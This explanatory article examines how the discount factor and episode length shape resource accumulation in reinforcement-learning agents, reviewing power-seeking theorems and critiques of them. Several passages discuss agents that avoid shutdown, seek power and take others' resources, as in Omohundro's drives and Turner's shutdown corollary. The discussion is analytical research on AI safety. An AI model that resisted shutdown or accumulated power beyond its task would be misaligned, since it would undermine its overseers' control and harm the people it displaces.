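# How the discount factor and episode length affect resource accumulation in trained agents

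## Discounting, episodes and instrumental resources

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Before training, the designers choose a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and an episode length, which sets how long the environment runs before it resets. Together these determine whether an agent benefits from building up resources now for use later. They therefore matter to a long-running argument about whether advanced AI systems would gather money, energy or computing power almost regardless of the task their designers gave them.

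### An agent with one coin

Suppose an agent starts with one coin. It can spend the coin immediately or put it in a bank that accepts only one deposit and returns two coins ten steps later. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each coin it spends and no other reward.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here, that is how many coins the agent holds and how many steps remain until the bank pays. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as spend, deposit or wait. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "always spend at once" or "deposit, wait, then spend both".

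The *return* is the total reward from now on, with later rewards scaled down. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) writes it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the present step and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, and distant rewards count almost in full when γ is close to 1.

Spending the coin at once gives a return of 1. Depositing it gives 2γ¹⁰, which is about 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and about 1.81 at γ = 0.99. So an agent with γ = 0.9 should spend the coin and one with γ = 0.99 should deposit it, even though the bank and the reward function are the same. Depositing gives the higher return when γ is above about 0.933.

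In a finite problem, changing γ can affect optimal behaviour only through switches of this sort. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace this to a 1966 result by Smallwood that the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each interval. Above a critical value of γ, the same policy stays optimal up to 1.

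A higher γ does not always favour the delayed option, because it increases the weight of late costs as well as late gains. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a choice between 10 now and a sequence of 0, then 50, then −50. The sequence is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with a very low γ gives the 50 little weight, while one with a very high γ counts the later loss almost as heavily as the gain.

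### Effective horizon and half-life

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth the same as 1/(1−γ) steps of undiscounted reward. This number is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. *POMRL* (2022) calls it the "effective planning horizon". The *half-life*, ln(0.5)/ln(γ), is the delay at which a reward counts for half as much as an immediate one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a more general quantity, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total weight, and the half-life is the case where that fraction is one half.

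| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Delay at which a reward counts for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | about 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | about 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | about 4,603 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, and a reward that arrives exactly at the horizon keeps a little over a third of its undiscounted value. The half-life is more useful for the coin, because a deposit that doubles in ten steps is worth making exactly when the half-life is longer than ten steps.

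Both measures count steps, so interpreting them requires knowing how long a step lasts. In Murphy's illustration, with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 at professional level, trained with γ = 1 − 1/6300, according to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). Sixteen of its steps took 2.1 seconds, so its effective horizon was about 14 minutes in a game that lasts 40 on average. According to the paper, this long horizon was meant to give more weight to winning and less to short-term gains, including a form of resource gathering that players call "farming", which means killing weak units to collect gold.

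### Discounting as a chance of ending

γ can also be read as the probability that an episode continues after each step. Suppose a task has no discounting but ends permanently after each step with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. It is still running at step t with probability γᵗ, so a reward due then adds γᵗ times its size to the expected total. Summed over all steps, this total equals the discounted return, which *Mismatched No More* (2021) proves by regrouping the sum. Such a task lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is the effective horizon again. In the coin example at γ = 0.9, the bank has about a 35% chance of still existing when the deposit falls due, so the promise of two coins is worth 0.70 coins.

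The equivalence holds only if the chance of termination is the same everywhere, and Dewanto and Gallagher warn that it may misdescribe tasks where termination depends on the state or on the agent's actions. This limitation matters here because one reason to gather resources is to use them to stay in operation. An agent might be able to use resources to reduce an actual risk of breakdown or shutdown, but it cannot use them to change γ.

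They also mention that economists would read (1−γ)/γ as an interest rate, which is about 11% per step at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99. The bank in the example pays about 7% per step, compounded, which makes saving worthwhile for the agent with γ = 0.99 but not for the one with γ = 0.9.

### Episodes and how they end

Training usually proceeds in episodes. The *episode length*, T, is the number of steps after which the environment stops and resets. An episode ends in *termination* if there is no more reward to collect, and in *truncation* if a time limit stops it when the task could have continued.

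*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for training environments, illustrates the difference between termination and truncation with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, the agent should drive as fast as possible, even if the car would crash just beyond the line. If the finish line is a truncation, the agent has a reason to drive as though the race continued, going somewhat slower to keep the car on the road.

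If the coin agent's episode has ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, it ends before the bank pays at step 10. If the end is a termination, no discount factor, not even γ = 1, makes the deposit worthwhile. If it is a truncation, the outcome depends on how the learning algorithm handles the reward that the agent never observed.

A fixed T also works differently from a γ with the same average lifetime. Under discounting alone, the expected remaining lifetime is the same at every step, so an agent that would deposit a coin at step 0 would also deposit it at step 5,000, whereas under a fixed T the right choice changes as the end approaches. Designers can use the two settings together or separately. Murphy notes that they can set γ = 1 when T is known, because the total reward is finite even without discounting. If a task has no end and no discounting, the total may be infinite, so designers usually use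 the long-run average reward per step instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a separate type of problem.

### Optimal policies and learned ones

For a given environment, reward function and discount factor, an *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy beats. In the coin example, we can find it with one line of arithmetic. A *learned policy* is whatever policy a training algorithm has reached after a finite amount of experience, and it can fall short of optimal. For example, an agent that has always spent its coin within a step or two has never seen the bank pay out, so it may keep spending even at γ = 0.99, where depositing the coin is optimal.

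A longer horizon also does not always help an agent with limited data. *POMRL* separates the discount factor an agent plans with from the one used to score it. When the agent has only a rough model of its environment, the best planning horizon can be shorter than the scoring horizon, and it lengthens as data accumulate. So a higher γ might not lead an agent to save, either because saving does not increase its return or because the agent never learned that it does.

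This gap matters because the main theorems about power-seeking concern only optimal policies. Most later theorems build on the model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Turner and colleagues expect their key conclusions to generalize to learned policies, but they acknowledge that in high-dimensional environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal.

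### Means that serve many ends

A coin is useful to an agent only for what it can buy. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some things are useful in this way for so many goals that very different agents would have reason to want them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. A drive, in this sense, is a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

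The standard version of the thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom thought "drive" was a misleading word for these aims, since people have no drive to fill out tax returns even though doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with most of their other plans. Resources fit the thesis because, with good enough technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. Even an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that it had made 32, provided the checking had no relevant downside.

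Bostrom discusses discounting in two footnotes. In one, he says that a very high discount rate (a low γ) strongly discourages an agent from investing in new technology. In the other, he considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially while the speed of light limits its resources to polynomial growth, and he denies that it would ever find expansion no longer worthwhile. These claims are compatible because whether an investment is worthwhile depends on the delay between spending resources and getting the benefit, not on the date. Discounting reduces the present value of both the resources spent on a space probe launched a hundred million years from now and what the probe will bring back, so the distant launch date does not make the probe less worthwhile. But at a low enough γ, the wait between launch and benefit makes the investment not worthwhile at any date.

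### Options, resources and power over others

Discussions of this topic often conflate keeping options open, holding resources, and having power over other agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists resources and open options as separate candidates for convergent goals, then treats many such goals as forms of power-seeking. That is reasonable for some purposes, but it is a mistake when measuring what a trained agent does, because gaining resources can reduce an agent's options. The agent that deposits its coin doubles its resources, but for ten steps it can only wait. If it kept the coin forever, it would keep every option but accumulate nothing.

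The theorems are mostly about options rather than resources. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their formal measure, POWER, is how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. They use "money is power" as an illustration, but the mathematics compares sets of possible futures and gives accumulated resources no special role. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a more sceptical paper, also separates options from resources. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly drawn desires is biased towards choices that leave more choices for later, but finds no corresponding bias towards acquiring resources.

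Seeking power over others goes beyond accumulating resources, and the coin agent has nobody to take resources from. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later piece from Omohundro's website, predicts that AI systems will be motivated to take others' resources by means ranging from trade to murder. Turner and colleagues are more guarded, writing that they have no formal account yet of whether an agent that seeks POWER usually leaves other agents with less of it, or of the conditions under which this would happen.

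An agent also may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help with most of a person's aims, yet few people try to become one, given the time it takes and the odds of failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three increasingly strong claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and, much stronger still, that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An experiment in which an agent hoards coins in a small simulated world could support the second claim but would provide very little evidence for the third.

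Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, an optimal policy will usually gain power by accumulating resources, leaving any other agents worse off. Gallow's and Tarsney's frameworks can't test this directly because their agents rank whole outcomes instead of adding up discounted rewards, so there is no discount factor to vary.

For trained agents, the narrower question is whether raising γ or T makes an agent accumulate more when everything else is held fixed. The answer is informative only if the accumulated resource is a means to reward rather than rewarded in itself. An agent rewarded for every coin it holds would collect coins even at γ = 0, so we could not infer from its hoard how far ahead it had learned to plan.

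## What the power-seeking theorems prove at each discount factor

Turner and colleagues prove theorems about options, but their claim about resources is a conjecture. The theorems also do not all hold at the same discount factors (γ). Some hold at every γ from 0 to 1 but require an environment with exact symmetries. The better-known results, including the one about avoiding shutdown, cover only agents that maximize long-run reward per step, which is the case γ = 1. None of the theorems describes how behaviour changes as γ rises, so the claim that a higher γ leads to more resource accumulation needs a separate argument.

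### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theory with a small environment. From the starting point, the agent can go to a dead end, where it stays forever, or into a left or right room that it can never leave. Beyond its entrance, each room has two connected states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay only in the lower state, and if it moves to the upper one, it must return on the next step.

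A *visit distribution* lists how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with each visit discounted by γ for every step of delay. Staying in the lower-left state forever gives 1/(1−γ) discounted visits to that state. Moving back and forth between it and the upper state gives 1/(1−γ²) visits to the lower-left state and γ/(1−γ²) to the upper one. At γ = 0.9, that is 10 visits in the first case, and about 5.3 and 4.7 in the second. The total for any policy is 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon.

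A policy's return is the sum, over all states, of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. The visit distributions available from a state therefore list everything the agent can do from there, whatever the rewards are. Turner and colleagues compare these lists when they write that one state offers more options than another.

POWER turns the list into a number:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of (optimal return from s − reward at s)

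The definition of POWER subtracts the reward at s because the agent is already there and cannot control it. The factor (1−γ)/γ keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, and we can read it as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from the next step onwards.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. In the dead end, the agent receives only that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. From either of the two inner states of the right room, the agent can reach and stay in whichever has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3 in those states, and neither value depends on γ.

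From the lower-left state, the agent can be in whichever of the two states has the higher reward one step from now and on every second step after that. On the steps in between, it is always in the lower state, where the average reward is 1/2. The lower-left state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead finds the left room as good as the right one, and only a more far-sighted agent accounts for the forced returns. Raising γ therefore does not always raise POWER, and here it leaves two of the values unchanged and lowers the third.

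### What "most reward functions" means

Which state has more POWER depends on the reward functions being averaged. If only the dead end ever gives a positive reward, it has the most POWER. To get a general result, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and form every version of it that can be made by swapping rewards between states. They call this set an *orbit*. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly satisfy it as strictly violate it.

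*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simple example from the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a player can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and the best outcome in the other four requires staying alive. The same count holds for any three different numbers, so the result does not depend on the size of the rewards.

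The result depends on giving every version equal weight. If designers were ten times as likely to write each death-favouring version as each of the others, death would be the best outcome in 20 cases out of 24. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their definition of "most" also includes an even split, though they give extra conditions under which the split cannot always be even.

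### Results at every γ and results at γ = 1

| Result | Discount factors | What holds for most reward functions | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | All, 0 to 1 | One state has at least as much POWER as another | Its visit distributions include a relabelled copy of the other's |
| Proposition 6.9 | All, 0 to 1 | One action leads to at least as much POWER as another, and is optimal at least as often | The same, and the two actions lead to suitably separate parts of the environment |
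| Proposition 6.12 | γ = 1 | One state has at least as much POWER as another | Its long-run behaviours include a copy of the other's |
| Theorem 6.13 | γ = 1 | Average-optimal policies end up in the larger of two sets of long-run behaviours | The larger set includes a copy of the smaller, and the sets share no states with the remaining alternatives |
| Corollary 6.14 | γ = 1 | Average-optimal policies do not end up in any one given permanent state | The agent can reach at least one other |
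| Lemma 5.3 | Close enough to 1 | Strict POWER comparisons at γ = 1 still hold | None, but "close enough" depends on the environment |
| Resource accumulation | Near 1 | Conjecture only | – |

Proposition 6.9 covers the choice between the two rooms. If we relabel the states, the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, on the same schedule, and more. So going right is optimal at least as often as going left, at every γ. At γ = 0 with independent, identically distributed rewards, the two are optimal equally often, because a fully short-sighted agent compares only the rewards at the two entrances.

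The condition is hard to meet because the timing of visits must match exactly. If the corridor to the right room is one step longer, the room's visit distributions no longer include an exact copy of the left room's. The proposition then does not apply, even if the right room has a thousand states.

At γ = 1, the length of the corridor doesn't matter, because Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, which ignores what happens on the way. Many more environments satisfy the theorems' conditions here than at lower discount factors. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. In that case, Corollary 6.14 implies that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for most reward functions if the agent can reach other permanent states instead.

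The corollary is about where agents end up. A robot that could idle anywhere in a room will tend not to idle forever at one particular spot, but it may well pass through that spot. The corollary applies equally to any given permanent state, including shutdown and holding the largest possible hoard.

Lemma 5.3 extends the POWER results to values of γ slightly below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still does at values of γ close enough to 1. The lemma doesn't give a general figure for how close γ must be, and it doesn't establish which action is optimal.

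A choice that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where, at γ = 1, going north leads to POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to POWER of 2/3, yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3. Every long-run behaviour available from the north-east is also available from the north, along with some extra ones. For most reward functions, the extra behaviours are not worth having and going north is a detour. Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by comparing sets of long-run behaviours that do not overlap, as when the agent faces a fork and cannot turn back.

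### A fork with a delay

The theorems do not show how often each side of a fork is optimal at a discount factor such as γ = 0.9, but we can calculate this exactly in a simple case.

An agent chooses between two branches. One leads straight to a single permanent state. The other passes through d intermediate states, one step each, and then offers a choice of n permanent states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If we multiply all returns by 1−γ and leave out the delay that the two branches share, the first branch is worth X, the reward of its permanent state. The second is worth a weighted average of the intermediate rewards, with combined weight 1−γᵈ, and the best of the n permanent rewards, with weight γᵈ.

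X is uniform, so the chance that it falls below any number between 0 and 1 is that number. The probability that the second branch is optimal therefore equals its expected value. Intermediate rewards average 1/2 and the best of n draws averages n/(n+1), which gives

P(second branch is optimal) = 1/2 + γᵈ × (n/(n+1) − 1/2)

With three permanent states and one intermediate state, this is 0.5 + 0.25γ. Longer delays make γ matter much more:

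| γ | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 72.6% | 59.2% |
| 0.999 | 75.0% | 74.8% | 72.6% |

Proposition 6.9 does not apply to this fork, since the two branches reach their permanent states at different times. Theorem 6.13 does apply, but only at γ = 1, where the formula gives n/(n+1). The formula fills in the values between, and here a higher γ does favour the branch with more options. (If the episode terminated before the agent got past the intermediate states, the probability would be exactly one half at every γ.)

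This is an average, and individual reward functions can show the opposite effect. With n = 3 and d = 1 again, 30% of reward functions switch from the single permanent state to the branch with three as γ rises from 0 to 1. Another 5% switch in the opposite direction, because the intermediate state has a high reward and none of the three permanent states after it does. The remaining 65% never switch. So someone who trained agents on one reward function at several discount factors could see a move towards more options, a move away from them, or no change, and each result would be consistent with the formula.

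### When a low γ favours more options

The fork does not give a general rule. Suppose the agent can step into any of three rooms on the left, which all lead to the same permanent state, or into one room on the right, which leads to a choice of three permanent states. Rewards are again independent and uniform.

At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Three of the four available rooms are on the left, so going left is optimal with probability 3/4. At γ = 1, only the permanent states count, and three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. At γ = 1/2, left and right are equally likely to be optimal, because immediate and later rewards have equal total weight and swapping them turns one branch into the other.

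Both sides offer three routes, and γ determines whether early or late choices matter more to the agent. With ten rooms on the left instead of three, going left would be optimal with probability 10/11 at γ = 0 and still 1/4 at γ = 1. Raising γ from 0 to 1 would then move most agents away from the side with more routes.

Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theorems and finds the same kind of reversal in POWER itself. At γ = 0, if actions are deterministic and rewards are independent and identically distributed, the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors. At γ = 1, if the agent can stay put, doing so seeks at least as much POWER as any other action. Turner suggests that greedier agents might tend to accumulate short-term POWER and far-sighted agents long-term POWER. That seems a better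 summary than "higher γ, more options", and it means experimenters have to say which options they are counting.

### Average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal policies

The γ = 1 results use average reward per step as their criterion. Rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect this average, so an average-optimal agent can waste any finite number of steps before it settles into behavior that maximizes the average.

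The agent with one coin can never collect more than two coins' worth of reward in total, so its long-run average reward is 0 whatever it does. Depositing the coin, spending it at once and holding it forever are therefore all average-optimal, and the criterion cannot rank them.

A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal at every γ above some value below 1. The coin agent's only Blackwell-optimal policy is to deposit the coin and spend both coins once they arrive. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) notes that every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, but the reverse is not true. It defines the *Blackwell discount factor* as a value such that any policy optimal at a γ above it is also Blackwell-optimal. For the coin agent, this value is again 0.933.

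In every environment with finitely many states and actions, there is a discount factor below 1 above which the set of optimal policies stays the same. To see this, consider policies that always take the same action in a given state. For any two of them and any starting state, the difference between their returns is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many such policies and starting states, the ranking of the policies from each state stops changing at some γ below 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same argument yields Smallwood's finite set of intervals.

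How close the last crossing comes to 1 depends on the environment and the rewards. In the fork, suppose the single permanent state gives a reward of 0.6 per step, each intermediate state gives 0.2, and the best of the later permanent states gives 0.9. The second branch is better when γᵈ exceeds 4/7, where d is the number of intermediate states. The threshold for γ is therefore 0.571 with one intermediate state, 0.946 with ten and 0.9944 with a hundred. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a general upper bound for environments with rational rewards and probabilities, but the bound also depends on those numbers, so no single value such as 0.99 counts as "far-sighted" in every environment.

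*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends this type of bound to games between two players with opposed interests. If an interest rate is low enough for every one-player problem created by fixing one player's policy, it is also low enough for the game.

An experimenter who varied γ only above the Blackwell discount factor would therefore see no change in optimal behaviour, even in an environment where saving resources leads to much more reward.

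Theorem 6.13 is about average-optimal policies, so it does not by itself cover an agent with γ = 0.999. Turner's dissertation largely resolves this limitation by showing that, for almost all reward functions, the average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal criteria lead to the same long-run behaviour. The criteria can differ only if two different long-run behaviours tie for the highest average reward, and the set of reward functions with such ties has zero volume.

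A set of reward functions with zero volume can still include ones that are common in practice. Turner's exception is a reward function that gives 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, which is the sort of thing a person would write. Most versions of it make going up, where more states lie, strictly Blackwell-optimal, but most also make going down at least tied for average-optimal. The coin agent has the same problem, since nearly everything it can do gives a reward of 0. Even without ties, the agreement holds only in the limit as γ approaches 1. At any fixed γ, reward functions with a higher Blackwell discount factor may still lead to different behaviour, which is why the fork's 75% shrinks to 59.2% at γ = 0.99 with a hundred steps of delay.

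### How far the counting goes

Thorstad doubts that counts of this kind reveal much about how any agent will behave. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most ways of shuffling its values would make it stay on, because it acts on the values it has. Thorstad also disputes that the agent could easily have ended up with shuffled values. He gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It is not plausible that this person could easily have had the two numbers reversed.

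This is a strong objection to applying the theorems to a system whose designers chose its reward function and training carefully. It is weaker for an experiment in which a researcher assigns rewards to states at random, because equal weighting is then correct by construction. Such an experiment shows how the environment and γ shape behaviour under random rewards, which may or may not resemble behaviour under rewards that people write.

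Another of Thorstad's objections is harder to design around. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can explore freely but never leave. For example, the agent might count sheep there, with a different state for each count. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so Proposition 6.9 implies that most reward functions favour entering it, at every γ. If we accept that conclusion, we can easily fix the danger by adding a Dreamland. If we reject it because Dreamland's states are all much alike, we also can't argue from the number of states in the original case.

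Dreamland shows that the results depend on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. Money raises the same difficulty, since the modeller chooses whether a hundred coins are one state or a hundred.

### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues extend their claim from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources in a single sentence, which they present as extrapolation. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this step and considers two they might have had in mind. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, replies that disempowering humans could also close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second is that seeking POWER already amounts to seeking resources. Thorstad replies that POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want more of it in order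 to save the whales.

Turner also proves that at γ = 1 the agent cannot expect any action to increase its POWER. If it has a guaranteed route to a better position, its present position already has at least as much POWER, because delay does not reduce the value of later rewards. So an agent with one coin and a guaranteed way to earn a million has at least as much POWER as an agent that already holds the million. Seeking POWER at γ = 1 therefore means keeping access to what the agent can already reach, and accumulating resources does not increase POWER.

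Below γ = 1, holding a stock of resources adds POWER because the agent doesn't have to wait to acquire them, but the gain shrinks as γ rises. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. POWER is therefore a poor measure of accumulation at the discount factors the conjecture is about. The exception is a resource that will be gone if the agent waits, perhaps because another agent takes it. Failing to take such a resource can lower POWER even at γ = 1.

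A vault of coins illustrates the difference between having options and having resources. Suppose the agent can add or remove one coin per step, hold anything from 0 to 100 coins, and stop at any number. Each number is a state with its own random reward. At γ = 1, the agent goes to the number with the highest reward, which is equally likely to be any of the 101. It is therefore as likely to end with an empty vault as a full one, and it ends with 50 coins on average.

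At a low γ, the agent stops at a nearby coin count that gives good reward. Raising γ would therefore lead an agent that starts with an empty vault to accumulate coins and one that starts with a full vault to give them away. To predict hoarding, we have to add an assumption to the theorems about what coins do, such as that they give access to states the agent could not otherwise reach.

Tarsney comes closer to supplying it in a more general setting. The agent moves through a finite decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. Its preferences come from a random process that treats all outcomes alike and rules none of them out. Tarsney measures power by the set of *lotteries* the agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities.

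If one position allows every lottery that a second allows, and some others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the second's lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can improve its chances whatever it wants, the agent chooses the first with probability 1 and will even accept a sufficiently small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can work this way, but admits that this requires considerable idealization.

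Real choices rarely expand the possibilities in every direction, because accumulating resources usually means giving something up now. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose, for example, that there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

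An agent that likes nine of the ten prefers the first position, because it is certain to get something it likes there and has an 11/12 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one prefers the second position, because its chance is 1/4 there and 1/9 in the first, so neither position is more powerful for every agent. Tarsney expects the theory to predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to almost any agent.

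Tarsney gives a better reason than Turner and colleagues do to expect agents to want all-purpose resources. But Tarsney's framework has no discount factor, so we can't use it to work out how patient an agent must be before it starts to save.

### Agents that are not optimal

The results so far assume that the agent finds the best policy. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER based on the policies that an agent actually knows, which can differ greatly from the original version. In their example, the agent first goes left or right. On the left, it can easily find two permanent states. On the right, it can easily find one, and it can reach two others only by choosing one particular action for each from an astronomically large number.

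With uniform rewards, an optimal agent has POWER of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. Even after exploring for a reasonable length of time, a learning agent will not have found the hidden actions, so its POWER on the right is only 1/2. The optimal agent therefore goes right and the learning agent goes left, each toward the side where it has more POWER.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They treat decision-making, including a whole training run, as a process that turns settings, such as a reward function, into choices. The process is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if swapping values in the settings can turn every case where it picks the first set into a case where it picks the second. If there are n such swaps and they never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings in every orbit lead to the second set as to the first.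 In the fork at γ = 1, there are three swaps, one for each later permanent state, so the odds are three to one.

Many procedures qualify. Turner and Tadepalli show that maximizing reward does, and so does a simple learning algorithm that tries actions, records the rewards and then picks the action that looks best. A procedure that always picks the same action does not qualify.

The main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to find keys, swords and other items in a large temple. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it settle anywhere else. Suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms, and the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. If it stays in the first room, the key there must give more reward than the sword outside. If the two rewards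 were swapped, it would leave to get the sword.

From such cases they argue that better training algorithms will be more retargetable, and so more prone to power-seeking. They acknowledge that this argument is speculative, and their analysis of the game is only partly formal. They also warn that a trained network may not be trying to maximize its reward function, because reward changes the network during training but does not guarantee what it pursues afterwards.

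The retargetability theorems do not vary γ, but it affects whether an agent is retargetable. In the fork with a hundred intermediate states, suppose the single permanent state has reward 0.9, the three later ones 0.8 each, and the intermediate states 0.1. The agent takes the branch to the single permanent state. If the 0.9 is swapped with one of the 0.8s, the agent changes branches at γ = 1 but not at γ = 0.9, because everything beyond the hundredth step then carries less than 0.003% of the total weight. A short horizon can thus limit retargetability as DQN's poor exploration does, but a designer can lengthen the horizon by changing one number.

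## When accumulating pays, and how a fixed end date stops it

In the power-seeking theorems, having a hundred coins is just another state, so we cannot work out when an agent should save without also specifying what resources do. In the simplest case, the agent gives up some reward now for something that produces more reward later, which economists call investment. Whether investing is worthwhile depends mostly on how the agent's horizon compares with the time it takes to recover the reward it gave up.

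### The payback rule

Suppose an agent can buy a machine for 10 units of reward. From the next step on, the machine produces 1 unit of reward per step forever. The discounted total is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1−γ). This exceeds 10 when γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909.

Buying the machine is worthwhile only if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is more than one step longer than the machine's payback time. The extra step is needed because the machine produces nothing at the step when the agent buys it. For a payback time of P steps, γ must be above P/(P+1). This machine's payback time is 10 steps, so γ must be above 10/11, or about 0.91.

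Now suppose that the agent does not discount but the episode terminates at a fixed time. The machine produces 1 unit for every step that remains after the purchase, so it is worth buying if more than 10 steps remain. With discounting and a fixed end together, a machine bought with n steps remaining is worth γ(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ):

| γ | Fewest remaining steps at which the machine is worth buying |
|---|---|
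| 1 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 15 |
| 0.92 | 25 |
| 0.91 | 48 |
| 0.9 | never worth buying |

A short episode or a low discount factor can each rule out buying the machine. It isn't worth buying in a ten-step episode at any value of γ, or at γ = 0.9 in an episode of any length. In a 1,000-step episode, agents with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 would both buy it at the start, and would differ only in how close to the end they would still buy it.

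The rule also depends on how long the machine lasts and what it can be sold for. If it breaks after eight steps, it never earns back its price, however patient the agent is. If it can be sold for the full 10 units just before the end, an agent that doesn't discount should buy it even with very few steps left, because everything the machine produces is profit. A fixed end discourages accumulation only if leftover resources are worth less than they cost.

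### When agents should save everything or nothing

An agent that can reinvest its gains faces what economists call the savings problem. In *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022) describe a version in which the agent receives an income at each step, earns interest on what it saves, and gets reward only by spending. They note that deciding when to charge a battery is mathematically similar, for example when an operator uses grid electricity to pump water up into a reservoir.

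In their version, reward is proportional to spending, so the tenth coin spent in a step gives as much reward as the first. Suppose savings grow by a fraction g per step. Spending a coin now gives a reward of 1, and keeping it for one step before spending it gives γ(1+g). If γ(1+g) is above 1, the agent should keep the coin. The comparison is the same at the next step and for every other coin, so it should keep everything. If γ(1+g) is below 1, it should spend everything at once.

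Accumulating pays when γ is above 1/(1+g), where g is the growth rate of savings per step. This threshold is about 0.952 when savings grow by 5% per step and 0.990 when they grow by 1%. For the bank in the coin example, it is the 0.933 found earlier.

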